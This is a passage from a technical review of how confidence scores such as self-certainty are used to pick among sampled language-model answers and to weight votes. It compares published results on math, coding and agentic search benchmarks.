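These versions can rank samples differently from the original. With $k = 2$, the three rows of the four-token example score 2.32, 1.80 and 0.71, which reverses their order under the full formula. The top-k version is high when the tokens ranked just below the most likely one are improbable, while the full version is high when the rest of the vocabulary is improbable.

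Entropy barely changes when the software drops the improbable tokens, because their combined probability is too small to affect it much. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between exact entropy and entropy computed from only the top 20 tokens. In full self-certainty, however, the improbable tokens have nearly all the weight.

It is less clear how much the choice matters for selection. Zhou and colleagues tested a related score, the average gap between the logit of the top token and that of a lower-ranked one. They measured the probability that a correct sample outscores an incorrect one for the same question, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, this probability was 0.614 with the third most probable token, 0.625 with the eleventh and 0.626 with the hundredth. Moving from the eleventh to the hundredth added almost nothing, but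 vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so even the hundredth is far from the improbable ones that dominate the full formula. Results for the top-20 version may therefore not hold for the original, or vice versa.

### Access to the probabilities

The choice of score also depends on what the interface to the model returns.

| Returned at each position | Scores a developer can compute |
|---|---|
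| Logits or probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Full self-certainty and all the others |
| The top 10 or 20 probabilities | Top-k averages and nearly exact entropy; also average log-probability, if the drawn token is covered |
| The probability of the drawn token | Average log-probability and perplexity |
| Text only | None |

Developers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get everything in the first row. Hosted services differ in what they return, sometimes between two models from the same company, so developers need to check the documentation for the specific model. They may also want to check whether the probabilities cover the model's private reasoning, which can be much longer than the visible answer, because a score computed from the visible answer alone may behave differently from the published results.

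If a service returns only text, a developer can still score that text with a separate open-weight model. Kim and Kim tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is much smaller than the models that wrote the samples. Selecting by self-certainty averaged 58.6% accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks when the larger models computed the scores and 56.2% when the small model did. Accuracy fell most on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions, from 46.1% to 41.5%.

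### The original experiments

Kang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. They drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and used the first N samples when they needed a smaller pool. They averaged results over five repetitions for the main comparisons.

Four of the benchmarks have short answers that a program can compare: GSM8K, MATH, LiveBench-Math, and CRUXEval-O. LiveBench-Math came out after the model, so it was less likely to be in the model's training data. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of a Python program.

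They excluded samples from which they could not extract an answer, most of which had not followed the format instructions, according to an earlier version of the paper. Their baseline is the first sample with an extractable answer, which is equivalent to a random choice among the remaining samples. This baseline can be higher than pass@1, which counts a missing answer as wrong. On LiveBench-Math, the baseline scored 17.7%, while greedy decoding scored 12.2%. Self-certainty's gain on that benchmark would look more than twice as large if it were measured against greedy decoding instead of this baseline.

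The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest pools, which had 32 samples for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others.

| Selector | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extractable answer | 17.7 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Lowest perplexity | 18.3 | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 22.0 | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 26.3 | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |

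Choosing by self-certainty beat both taking the first answer and choosing by perplexity on all four benchmarks. On MATH, it gained 7.6 points over the first answer, while majority voting on the same samples gained 14.3. Across the four benchmarks, self-certainty's gain was between 39% and 77% of voting's. Majority voting is therefore the better choice when a program can compare the answers.

Top-score selection relies on a single sample, so one confident mistake is enough to get a question wrong. In one of the paper's examples from GSM8K, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, so 16 glasses cost $64. Of six samples, the one with the highest self-certainty, 17.13, treated the prices as a geometric series and answered $12.50. The highest-scoring correct sample had a self-certainty of 16.94.

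Self-certainty had mixed results against reward models, which are separate models trained to score answers. A reward model that scores each reasoning step reached 95.2% on GSM8K, six points above self-certainty. Another, which scores whole answers, was one point above self-certainty on GSM8K and six points below it on CRUXEval-O. Scorio's documentation describes self-certainty as ranking candidates "as well as a trained verifier", which overstates its performance given the six-point gap on GSM8K.

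Kang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. On the MATH problems of medium difficulty, with 64 samples, the first extractable answer was correct 81.4% of the time, the answer with the highest self-certainty 84.1%, and the majority vote 87.6%. The three methods ranked in the same order as for the ordinary Llama model, though this was a single trial.

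Self-certainty is a more natural fit for choosing among programs, because they rarely match closely enough for majority voting. On LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with greedy decoding, a single random sample, and universal self-consistency, in which the model reads the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the others.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
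|---|---|---|
| Single random sample | 18.1% | 52.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.1% | 52.1% |
| Universal self-consistency, N = 8 | 19.0% | 54.5% |
| Self-certainty, N = 8 | 21.2% | 54.7% |
| Self-certainty, N = 64 | 21.9% | 55.4% |

With 64 samples, self-certainty scored 3.8 points higher than a random sample for Llama and 3.3 points higher for Qwen. For the stronger Qwen model, universal self-consistency was almost as good with the same eight samples, though it needs an extra model call. The paper's plot of LiveCodeBench results leaves out pass@N, so readers cannot tell what share of the available gain the selector recovered.

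The same score can guide a sample while the model is still writing it. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) generates several versions of the next reasoning step and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. In several comparisons on Qwen and Llama models, this method matched or beat majority voting while using a similar number of tokens.

### Why correct samples might score higher

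Kang and colleagues suggest that an early error lowers the model's confidence in everything that follows, so an average over the whole sample can detect it. Their evidence is one worked example. Two samples continue the same partial solution, which has reached the equation $x^2 - 12x + 16 = 0$. One wrongly factors it as $(x-4)(x-4)$, and the other correctly applies the quadratic formula. The incorrect sample scores 14.98 on its first step and 13.91 on its second, although the second step follows correctly from the first. The correct sample scores 16.92 and 17.01. Perplexity is nearly the same for both samples and slightly better for the incorrect one.

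The drop on the second step fits the explanation. But the correct sample already had a higher self-certainty at the first token, 17.53 to 14.85, before the wrong factors appeared, so the error cannot have caused that part of the difference.

Kim and Kim tested the idea on a larger scale, with ten samples per question from each of three models. If self-certainty depends on whether later steps follow from earlier ones, shuffling a sample's sentences before computing it should make selection worse. Shuffling lowered average accuracy over the five benchmarks only from 58.6% to 57.3%. Kim and Kim conclude that such scores mainly measure whether the text is locally fluent.

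That conclusion may be too strong. On MATH-500, shuffling lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.3%. In Kang and colleagues' experiment with eight samples, the gain from self-certainty on MATH was only 5.5 points, so a loss of 3.2 points could remove much of the benefit. A fair test would compare each loss with the selector's gain over random choice.

In another test, Kim and Kim hid the earlier steps from the model while it scored the later ones, and averaged the results over three confidence scores. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.0% to 45.5%, but accuracy rose in some other cases. The paper's text and tables give different values for several of these averages, so the exact figures are unreliable. Early errors may well contribute to the gain on some benchmarks, but neither paper shows that they account for most of it.

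The other explanation concerns length. Kang and colleagues plotted each score against the number of characters in the sample on LiveBench-Math. Perplexity, entropy and the other measures gave longer samples better scores, while self-certainty had little relation to length. They give no correlation coefficient, and the plot combines samples from different questions. They also found that self-certainty falls as problems get harder, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. If longer samples scored higher within each question, the two trends could cancel out in the combined plot. A selector only compares samples for the same question, so the relevant test is whether self-certainty varies with length within a question.

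A training experiment also suggests that length matters. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the only reward. Qwen2.5-3B's responses became much longer than when it was rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, so the extra text was not just padding.

A sample's score also depends on the kind of text it contains. Using the top-20 version, Zhou and colleagues found an average self-certainty of 11.7 for tokens that contain words, 15.3 for punctuation and formatting, 16.4 for mathematical symbols and 19.5 for digits. The order was the same for all five models they tested. If a tenth of a sample's tokens were digits instead of words, its average would be about 0.8 higher. A correct solution written mostly in prose could therefore score lower than an incorrect one written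 mostly in equations.

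## What confidence tells you, and how to combine it with a vote

A sample can have a high confidence score because the question is easy for the model, or because the sample is better than the others for the same question. Only the second helps a selector, because it compares samples only within a question. The usual tests of confidence scores don't separate the two.

### Easy questions and correct samples

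Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions and ten samples for each. On the first question nine samples are correct, and all ten score 1. On the second only one is correct, and all ten score 0.

A common measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect samples is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To compute it, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect sample and count how often the correct one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The twenty samples together form 100 such pairs:

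- In 81 pairs, the correct sample comes from the first question and the incorrect one from the second, so the correct one scores higher.
- In 18 pairs, both come from the same question and tie, which adds 9.
- In one pair, the correct sample comes from the second question and scores lower.

The pooled AUROC is therefore 90/100, or 0.9. Within each question, every pair is tied, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, and choosing the answer with the highest score is the same as choosing at random.

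A confidence score can also be well calibrated without helping to choose among answers to the same question. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the samples that score 0.8 are correct. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

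They found the same mismatch in experiments on nine open-weight models and four benchmarks. When they asked each model to rate its own answer as 0 or 1, the rating had the lowest calibration error of the four scores they tested, 0.005, but separated correct from incorrect samples for the same question only 52.2% of the time. P(True), the probability that the model gives to the rating "1", had six times the calibration error but separated them 62.3% of the time, the best of the four.

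### How well self-certainty separates samples of one question

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of information in September 2026. They drew 512 samples per question from each of five open-weight models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, 660,480 in total. They compared four scores, each averaged over the whole sample: the top-20 version of self-certainty, negative entropy, the log-probability of the most probable token, and the logit gap between the first and twentieth most probable tokens.

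The comparison between questions uses pairs of questions that a model answers correctly at different rates. It measures how often the question with the higher rate also has the higher average score. Chance is again 0.5.

| Model | Self-certainty, within questions | Self-certainty, between questions | Negative entropy, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.752 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.666 |
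| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.482 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.532 |

The logit gap also averaged 0.615 within questions, while the log-probability of the top token averaged 0.528. Self-certainty did better on the two AIME sets (0.623 and 0.638) than on GPQA-Diamond (0.583). For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance.

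The value of an AUROC of 0.615 is easiest to see with two samples. Let $q$ be the chance that one sample is correct and $A$ the within-question AUROC. Returning the sample with the higher score is right when both are correct, and also when exactly one is correct and it scores higher:

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)A = q + 2q(1-q)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

A perfect selector would gain $q(1-q)$ over a random pick, so the score recovers a fraction $2A-1$ of the available gain. That is 23% for an AUROC of 0.615, 34% for Qwen3-8B's 0.672 and 6% for GPT-OSS-20B's 0.529.

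The AUROC of self-certainty was higher, at 0.797, when Zhou and colleagues pooled the samples from all questions. But about 99% of the pairs in such a pool compare samples from different questions, so a developer cannot tell from a pooled AUROC of 0.8 whether a score would help choose among answers to the same question.

The advantage between questions comes partly from questions that a model always or never gets right. Excluding these questions lowered the between-question figure for self-certainty from 0.733 to 0.661. The within-question figure already excluded them, so it did not change, and the remaining gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

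Knowing which questions are hard can still help a developer decide how many samples to draw. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling until 32 samples had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had drawn 256 samples. This method, combined with a weighted vote, reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens that 256 samples would need. A plain majority vote over 32 samples reached 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens, so most of the saving came from drawing fewer samples.

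### Where in a sample the information lies

Some of the variation in a confidence score has nothing to do with correctness. Scores differ between digits, punctuation and words, and Zhou and colleagues found that they are also higher on the later tokens of a word than on the first. In two-token words, average self-certainty rose from 12.2 on the first token to 18.2 on the second, because there are few ways to finish a word once the model has written its start.

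Leaving such tokens out of the average helped very little. Scoring only the first piece of each word or number raised the within-question AUROC of self-certainty by 0.002, and leaving out digits and unclassified tokens raised it by 0.005. Both gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

Position within the sample mattered more. Averaged over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. Over the last 1,000 tokens it reached 0.626, slightly above the 0.615 for the whole sample, and over the last 5% it reached 0.651. Self-certainty also reached 0.626 over the last 1,000 tokens. For ranking questions, however, the first 1,000 tokens were almost as good as the whole sample, at 0.723 against 0.740.

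A likely reason is that samples for the same question begin similarly. The model restates the problem and considers possible approaches, and often hasn't yet made the mistake that will lead to a wrong answer. By the end of each sample, the model has settled on one solution, and its predictions depend on how that solution worked out. This also fits Kang and colleagues' suggestion that an early error lowers confidence in the text that follows. Averaging over the whole sample dilutes this late information, since the last 1,000 tokens are only a twentieth of a 20,000-token sample.

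When Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.628, so the answer itself isn't the source of the difference. They also divided the summary that follows the reasoning into quarters, which had AUROCs of 0.537, 0.535, 0.568 and 0.621, from first to last. But the content changes along with the position, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two matters.

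Using the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole sample also doesn't work better for every model. It raised the figure for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.529 to 0.584 but lowered it for Gemma 4-26B from 0.568 to 0.533.

### What happens when the reasoning is altered

Kim and Kim also based their view that confidence scores mostly measure fluency on two tests with Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. In one, GPT-4o mini reworded each sentence separately before scoring, which made selection by self-certainty 0.2 percentage points less accurate, a difference of one problem in 500. In the other, they scored only the opening part of each sample, and accuracy again hardly changed.

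Neither result is strong evidence, because self-certainty had already chosen a correct answer on 97.6% of these problems. A random pick would probably have done nearly as well, so even a useless score could not have lowered accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues found that the openings of samples were no better than chance, which also suggests that accuracy held up because the questions were easy.

The small average loss from shuffling sentences hides a similar problem. On MATH-500, the accuracy of selection by self-certainty changed as follows.

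| Model | Original order | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2% | 46.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 46.6% | 42.4% |

Shuffling lowered the results by six and four points for the two weaker models, where selection could make a bigger difference. For these models at least, self-certainty seems to depend partly on how the sentences follow from one another.

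Kim and Kim tried to isolate the part of confidence that depends on the question and the earlier steps. They scored each step again with that context hidden and subtracted half of the result from the ordinary score. The paper's text reports that this improved selection, but its table shows slightly lower accuracy than plain self-certainty on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. How predictable a step is without that context may therefore be useful for selection in its own right.

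Among correct samples, a high score can also go with better reasoning. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, took correct samples from two small Qwen3 models and had a judge rate their reasoning without knowing how each had been selected. The judge preferred the sample with the highest self-certainty to a random correct one more often than the reverse, by 13.2 percentage points for one model and 11.7 for the other, though more than half of the comparisons were ties. A judge may prefer fluent text, so this doesn't rule out Kim and Kim's explanation.

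### Weighting votes by rank

A score that is right about 60% of the time is a poor basis for choosing a single sample, but it can still improve a vote. Weighting votes by confidence is an older idea than language models. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) gives an example in which three people judge whether a suspect is guilty. Two vote one way with 51% confidence, and the third votes the other way with 76%. If the votes are independent and the confidence figures are accurate, the best weight for a vote is $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, where $c$ is the chance that the vote is right. The first two votes get a weight of 0.04 each and the third gets 1.15, so the third person's verdict wins.

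Self-certainty does not provide such a $c$, because a score of 17 is not a probability and a developer would need labels to convert it into one. Adding up the scores for each answer is nearly the same as counting votes, because a sample that scores 17 gets only 6% more weight than one that scores 16.

Kang and colleagues therefore use ranks. They sort the N samples by self-certainty, with rank 1 for the highest, and give each sample a vote of

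$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p.$$

The answer with the largest total wins. This is a variant of the Borda count, a voting method in which each place in a ranking is worth a fixed number of points. The exponent $p$ sets how much the ranking matters. At $p=0$ every vote is worth 1, which is ordinary majority voting. As $p$ grows, the top-ranked sample eventually outweighs all the others combined, and the rule becomes top-score selection.

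In an invented case with five samples, the model answers 24 twice and 30 three times.

| Rank by self-certainty | Answer | Vote at p = 0 | Vote at p = 1 | Vote at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 24 | | 2 | 7 | **29** |
| Total for 30 | | **3** | **8** | 26 |

The winning answer changes from 30 to 24 when $p$ reaches about 1.55. Even a very small positive $p$ breaks ties in favour of the answer with the higher-ranked samples.

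Kang and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores with a vote on MATH, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Rule | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Highest total self-certainty | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 0.5 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Rank-weighted vote, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Averaging the scores for each answer does badly because it ignores how many samples gave that answer. The average for a common answer stays near the middle of the range, while a wrong answer that appears once can have a very high score. Larger pools contain more of these one-off answers, so accuracy falls as N grows.

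The gains from rank weighting are small. Across the four short-answer benchmarks and two pool sizes that Kang and colleagues tested, average accuracy rose from 56.2% with majority voting to 56.5% with the best single exponent, $p=1.2$. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 64 samples, it rose from 87.6% to 88.1% in a single trial. They suggest $p=0.3$ for up to 16 samples and $p=1.2$ for 32 or more. Too large an exponent can do worse than majority voting, as $p=2$ did on MATH with 64 samples, where it scored 60.0%. They compared the exponents on the same benchmarks they report, so the best results are slightly optimistic.

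Gwak and Ritter found the same order on newer questions, including AIME 2026, with pools of two to eight samples. For Qwen3-4B, self-certainty alone averaged 33.8%, majority voting 33.9% and the rank-weighted vote 34.7%. For Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 25.4%, 25.9% and 26.3%.

### Stretching the scores, or dropping the weakest samples

Taubenfeld and colleagues keep the scores themselves but exaggerate the differences between them. Their method, confidence-informed self-consistency, gives sample $i$ with score $c_i$ the weight

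$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

and returns the answer with the largest total weight. Here $T$ has nothing to do with the sampling temperature. A very large $T$ gives every sample the same weight, and a $T$ near zero gives all the weight to the top sample.

The method worked best with P(True) as the confidence score. After each sample, the developer appends a rating request of about 20 tokens and reads the probability the model assigns to "1". With ten samples, this weighted vote was as accurate as a majority vote over 18.6 samples on average. With average token probability as the score, it matched a majority vote over 14.6 samples. Wang and colleagues gained nothing from probability weights in 2022, possibly because their raw weights were too similar to change many votes.

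But the stretching requires some labels. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned $T$ separately for each model and confidence score, using a labelled tenth of their data. With verbal ratings from 0 to 100, leaving $T$ at 1 made the weighted vote over ten samples worse than a majority vote. A rank-weighted vote doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but you still have to choose its exponent.

In small pools, much of the benefit of weighting votes by P(True) comes from breaking ties. With five samples, using P(True) only to break ties raised accuracy by 1.3% relative to majority voting, while the full weighted vote raised it by 1.6%. With ten samples, the gains were 0.7% and 1.1%. Returning the single sample with the highest P(True) lowered accuracy by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten.

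Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, discard samples before the vote. Their method, DeepConf, works as follows:

1. At each token, compute the top-k version of self-certainty.
2. Reduce these values to one score per sample. The options include the average over the whole sample, the average over the last 2,048 tokens, and the lowest average in any window of 2,048 tokens.
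3. Keep only the top 10% or the top 90% of samples by this score.
4. Hold a vote among the samples that remain, with each vote weighted by its score.

The lowest-window score is meant to catch a short stretch of confused reasoning that an average over the whole sample would hide. Fu and colleagues tested the options with 512 samples per question on 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Majority voting averaged 83.0%.

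| Part of the sample scored | Weighted vote, all samples | Weighted vote, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| First 10% of tokens | 83.0% | 81.9% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 84.4% |

Weighting by the raw scores hardly changed the result, again because the weights are so similar. Nearly all the gain came from filtering. Filtering by the first tenth of the sample made the result worse, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding about openings.

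The average gain is about one point, but accuracy can rise or fall by more than ten points. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, keeping the top 10% by whole-sample score raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%. With the lowest-window score, keeping the top 10% improved 12 of 20 combinations and made the other eight worse. Keeping the top 90% is safer but changes little, with an average gain of 0.17 points. DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where majority voting reached 97.0%. That difference is less than one of the test's 30 problems.

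DeepConf also has an online version, which saves tokens by abandoning samples partway through. It completes 16 samples, sets a threshold from their lowest-window scores, and stops any later sample whose score falls below it. It stops drawing new samples when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote.

On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-32B, the stricter setting used 67% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 samples. Abandoning weak samples alone would have reduced token use by 30%. The rest of the reduction came from stopping once the samples agreed, which a developer can do without any confidence score.

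### The methods compared on the same samples

Papers on these methods use different models, pool sizes and questions, so their gains are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues applied the main methods to the same pools of 256 samples. The figures are averages across their five models and three benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest self-certainty | 80.94% | 71.53% | 69.07% | 73.85% |
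| DeepConf, lowest windows, top 10% | 83.77% | 78.10% | 70.66% | 77.51% |
| Majority vote | 83.41% | 81.40% | 71.32% | 78.71% |
| DeepConf, last tokens, top 10% | 86.60% | 79.58% | 71.68% | 79.29% |
| Rank-weighted vote, self-certainty, p = 1.2 | 85.78% | 81.58% | 71.53% | 79.63% |
| Rank-weighted vote, last 500 tokens, p = 1 | 85.59% | 81.79% | 71.76% | 79.71% |

The last row uses the logit gap, and the second row averages the lowest-scoring tenth of the windows rather than taking the single lowest. Choosing by self-certainty alone scored 4.9 points below majority voting, but weighting votes by self-certainty rank scored 0.9 points above it. The two rank-weighted votes differ by less than a tenth of a point, so which tokens are scored matters little once there is a vote. Most of the improvement over majority voting came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

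The gain also tended to be larger for models with a higher within-question AUROC. With ranks based on the logit gap over the whole sample, the vote improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points for the two Qwen3 models and Gemma 4-E4B, whose AUROCs were around 0.65 or higher. It improved by 0.1 points for Gemma 4-26B and fell by 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

The online version of DeepConf did poorly in this comparison. Its stricter setting reached 76.89% with 17.6% of the tokens needed for 256 samples. A plain vote over 32 samples reached 78.27% with fewer tokens.

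### Why a weak score helps a vote but fails alone

Top-score selection depends only on the highest-scoring sample, while AUROC averages over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect sample. For example, a question might have 100 samples, 80 of them correct. If two of the 20 incorrect samples get stuck repeating themselves, their next tokens become very predictable and they get the two highest scores, so top-score selection picks an incorrect sample. If each correct sample outscores the other 18 incorrect ones 68% of the time on average, the within-question AUROC is still $0.9 \times 0.68 \approx 0.61$, about the average that Zhou and colleagues measured.

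Top-score selection gets this question wrong, although a random pick would be right 80% of the time. In a rank-weighted vote with $p=1$, the two repetitive samples hold 199 of the 5,050 points, or 4%. The correct samples hold about 84% of the points, slightly more than their 80% share of the pool. A larger pool makes top-score selection more likely to pick a sample with a misleadingly high score, because it has more chances to include one. In a vote, the random errors in the scores largely cancel out.

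The same calculation shows how much a weak score can change a vote. Suppose a fraction $q$ of a large pool is correct and all the incorrect samples give the same wrong answer. An average correct sample outscores half of the other correct samples and a fraction $A$ of the incorrect ones. With $p=1$, its weight is proportional to that position in the ranking, so the correct answer wins if

$$q\left[\frac q2 + (1-q)A\right] > \frac14.$$

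With $A=0.5$ the condition is $q>0.5$, the same as for a majority vote. With $A=0.615$ the correct answer needs only about 44% of the samples, and with GPT-OSS-20B's 0.529 it needs about 49%. The weights therefore change the result only when the two answers are nearly tied, where even slightly informative weights help. As long as $A$ is above 0.5, the weights cannot overturn a correct majority in a large pool. But if confident mistakes push $A$ below 0.5 on some question, the correct answer needs more than half of the samples to win.

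Weighting votes by even a perfect score can still select a wrong answer. With $A=1$ and $p=1$, the correct answer needs about 29% of the samples to win. In an example from Zhou and colleagues that uses raw scores as weights, four of five samples share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct sample scores 2. The wrong answer wins by 4 to 2, even though the highest-scoring sample is correct. If the four tied samples share their average rank, rank weights need an exponent above 2 to reverse this result. In Kang and colleagues' tests on short-answer benchmarks, an exponent of 2 already did worse than a majority vote, averaging 55.7% compared with 56.2%.

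## Why programs and agent runs are hard to count, and what can be counted instead

Majority voting is hard to beat on short-answer questions, but it needs answers that match. Zhao and colleagues write that it "does not generalize to complex settings such as coding and agentic tasks". This is true of most programs, but many agents finish a long run with a name or a date, which a developer can count like any other short answer.

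### What a count requires

Three conditions have to hold before a vote is likely to return a correct output:

- **An equivalence rule.** A procedure can decide, without labels, whether two outputs count as the same answer.
- **One correct group.** Correct outputs match each other, so their votes add up.
- **A lead.** More samples fall into the correct group than into any single wrong one.

A numerical answer easily meets the first two conditions. Even if one sample ends in $1/\sqrt3$ and another in $\sqrt3/3$, symbolic maths software can recognise that they are equal, as *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes.

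Majority voting is hard to apply to programs because two programs can do the same thing with different text. For example, two sorting functions may share almost no text if one calls Python's built-in sort and the other implements its own algorithm. Grouping samples by matching text therefore puts nearly every program in its own group. If eight samples form eight groups, each gets one vote, and breaking the tie at random is the same as picking a sample at random.

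An alternative is to compare what the programs do on the same input. Correct functions that sort plain numbers always return the same list, but two correct functions that sort customer records by age can put customers of the same age in a different order. Votes for correct programs then split between different outputs.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. For any program P, let A be a program that runs P, ignores its output and then prints 0, and let B be a program that just prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P stops, so a procedure that could compare every pair could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Some pairs can still be proved equivalent, but a selector that has to handle arbitrary code needs an approximation.

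Correct patches to a code repository often differ even in behaviour. For example, two patches can both fix the reported bug while one also changes an error message. To compare how patches behave, the developer also has to choose which parts of a large program to run.

A customer-service run produces a conversation and a changed database. The benchmark τ²-Bench checks both against an answer key. A developer without the key could give each run its own copy of the database and compare the final states. But the customer's replies depend on what the agent wrote, so two runs may contain different conversations. A real customer is also unlikely to repeat the conversation eight times.

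The third condition depends on the model and the task. A perfect equivalence rule doesn't help if most samples share a mistake.

### Agents that return short answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. An agent may need dozens of searches and page visits to answer one question, but its final answer is short. *KARL* (2026) says that answers in BrowseComp-Plus, a version that replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, "naturally form equivalence classes", so majority voting can be used.

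In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on three open-weight models eight times per question. The questions came from the two BrowseComp benchmarks and from HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each cell shows the accuracy of a single run, then the accuracy of a vote over eight runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus | HLE |
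|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% → 32.7% | 49.1% → 59.3% | 25.0% → 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% → 47.3% | 58.7% → 66.7% | 39.4% → 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% → 60.7% | 64.2% → 68.7% | 45.7% → 53.6% |

Voting helped in all nine cases, although the smallest gain was only two questions out of about 150. Lee and colleagues list voting as not applicable for three other benchmarks. The same agents have to produce a complete set of answers or a long report for those tasks, so the form of the output rules out voting.

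An older paper, *Aviary* (2024), supports this more directly. It tested agents on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions, where it is trivial to tell whether two answers match. Voting raised the agents' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a language model without tools. The researchers dropped failed and "unsure" runs before counting votes, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

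Voting still misses most of the available improvement. At least one of GLM-4.7-Flash's eight runs was correct on 59% of the BrowseComp questions, which is the ceiling for any method that chooses among them. Voting recovered about 17% of the gap between a single run and that ceiling. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a vote over eight runs on BrowseComp-Plus recovered 29% of the gap, scoring 67.3% against 59.2% for a single run and a ceiling of 86.7%.

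More runs may not help much. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) ran one agent forty times on each of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. A single run was right 54.1% of the time on average, and the vote over all forty runs was right 63.5% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the runs tended to converge on the same wrong answer.

Training can make this repetition worse. *TRACE* (2026) compared three versions of a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. The accuracies are averages over seven question-answering datasets.

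| Version | Single run | Vote over 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.6% | 38.1% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 36.6% | 46.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 45.1% |

The base model gained 13.5 points from voting, but the reinforcement-learning version gained only 1.1. Its runs retrieved much more repetitive evidence, so they had fewer independent chances to be right. After voting, it was slightly behind the version fine-tuned on examples. The gain also shrank for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, from 13.1 points for the base model to 0.7 for the reinforcement-learning version, though the latter stayed ahead by 0.4 points after voting. The model with the best single run may not be the best after voting, so voted accuracy is the better comparison for developers who plan to vote.

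On very hard questions, the correct answer may appear too rarely to win a vote. If one run in sixteen finds the right name and two others share a wrong one, voting won't select the right name. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a single run was right on 9.3% of questions, and at least one of 16 runs was right on 38.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest model confidence was right on 24.6%, which was better than voting.

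### When the runs repeat a mistake

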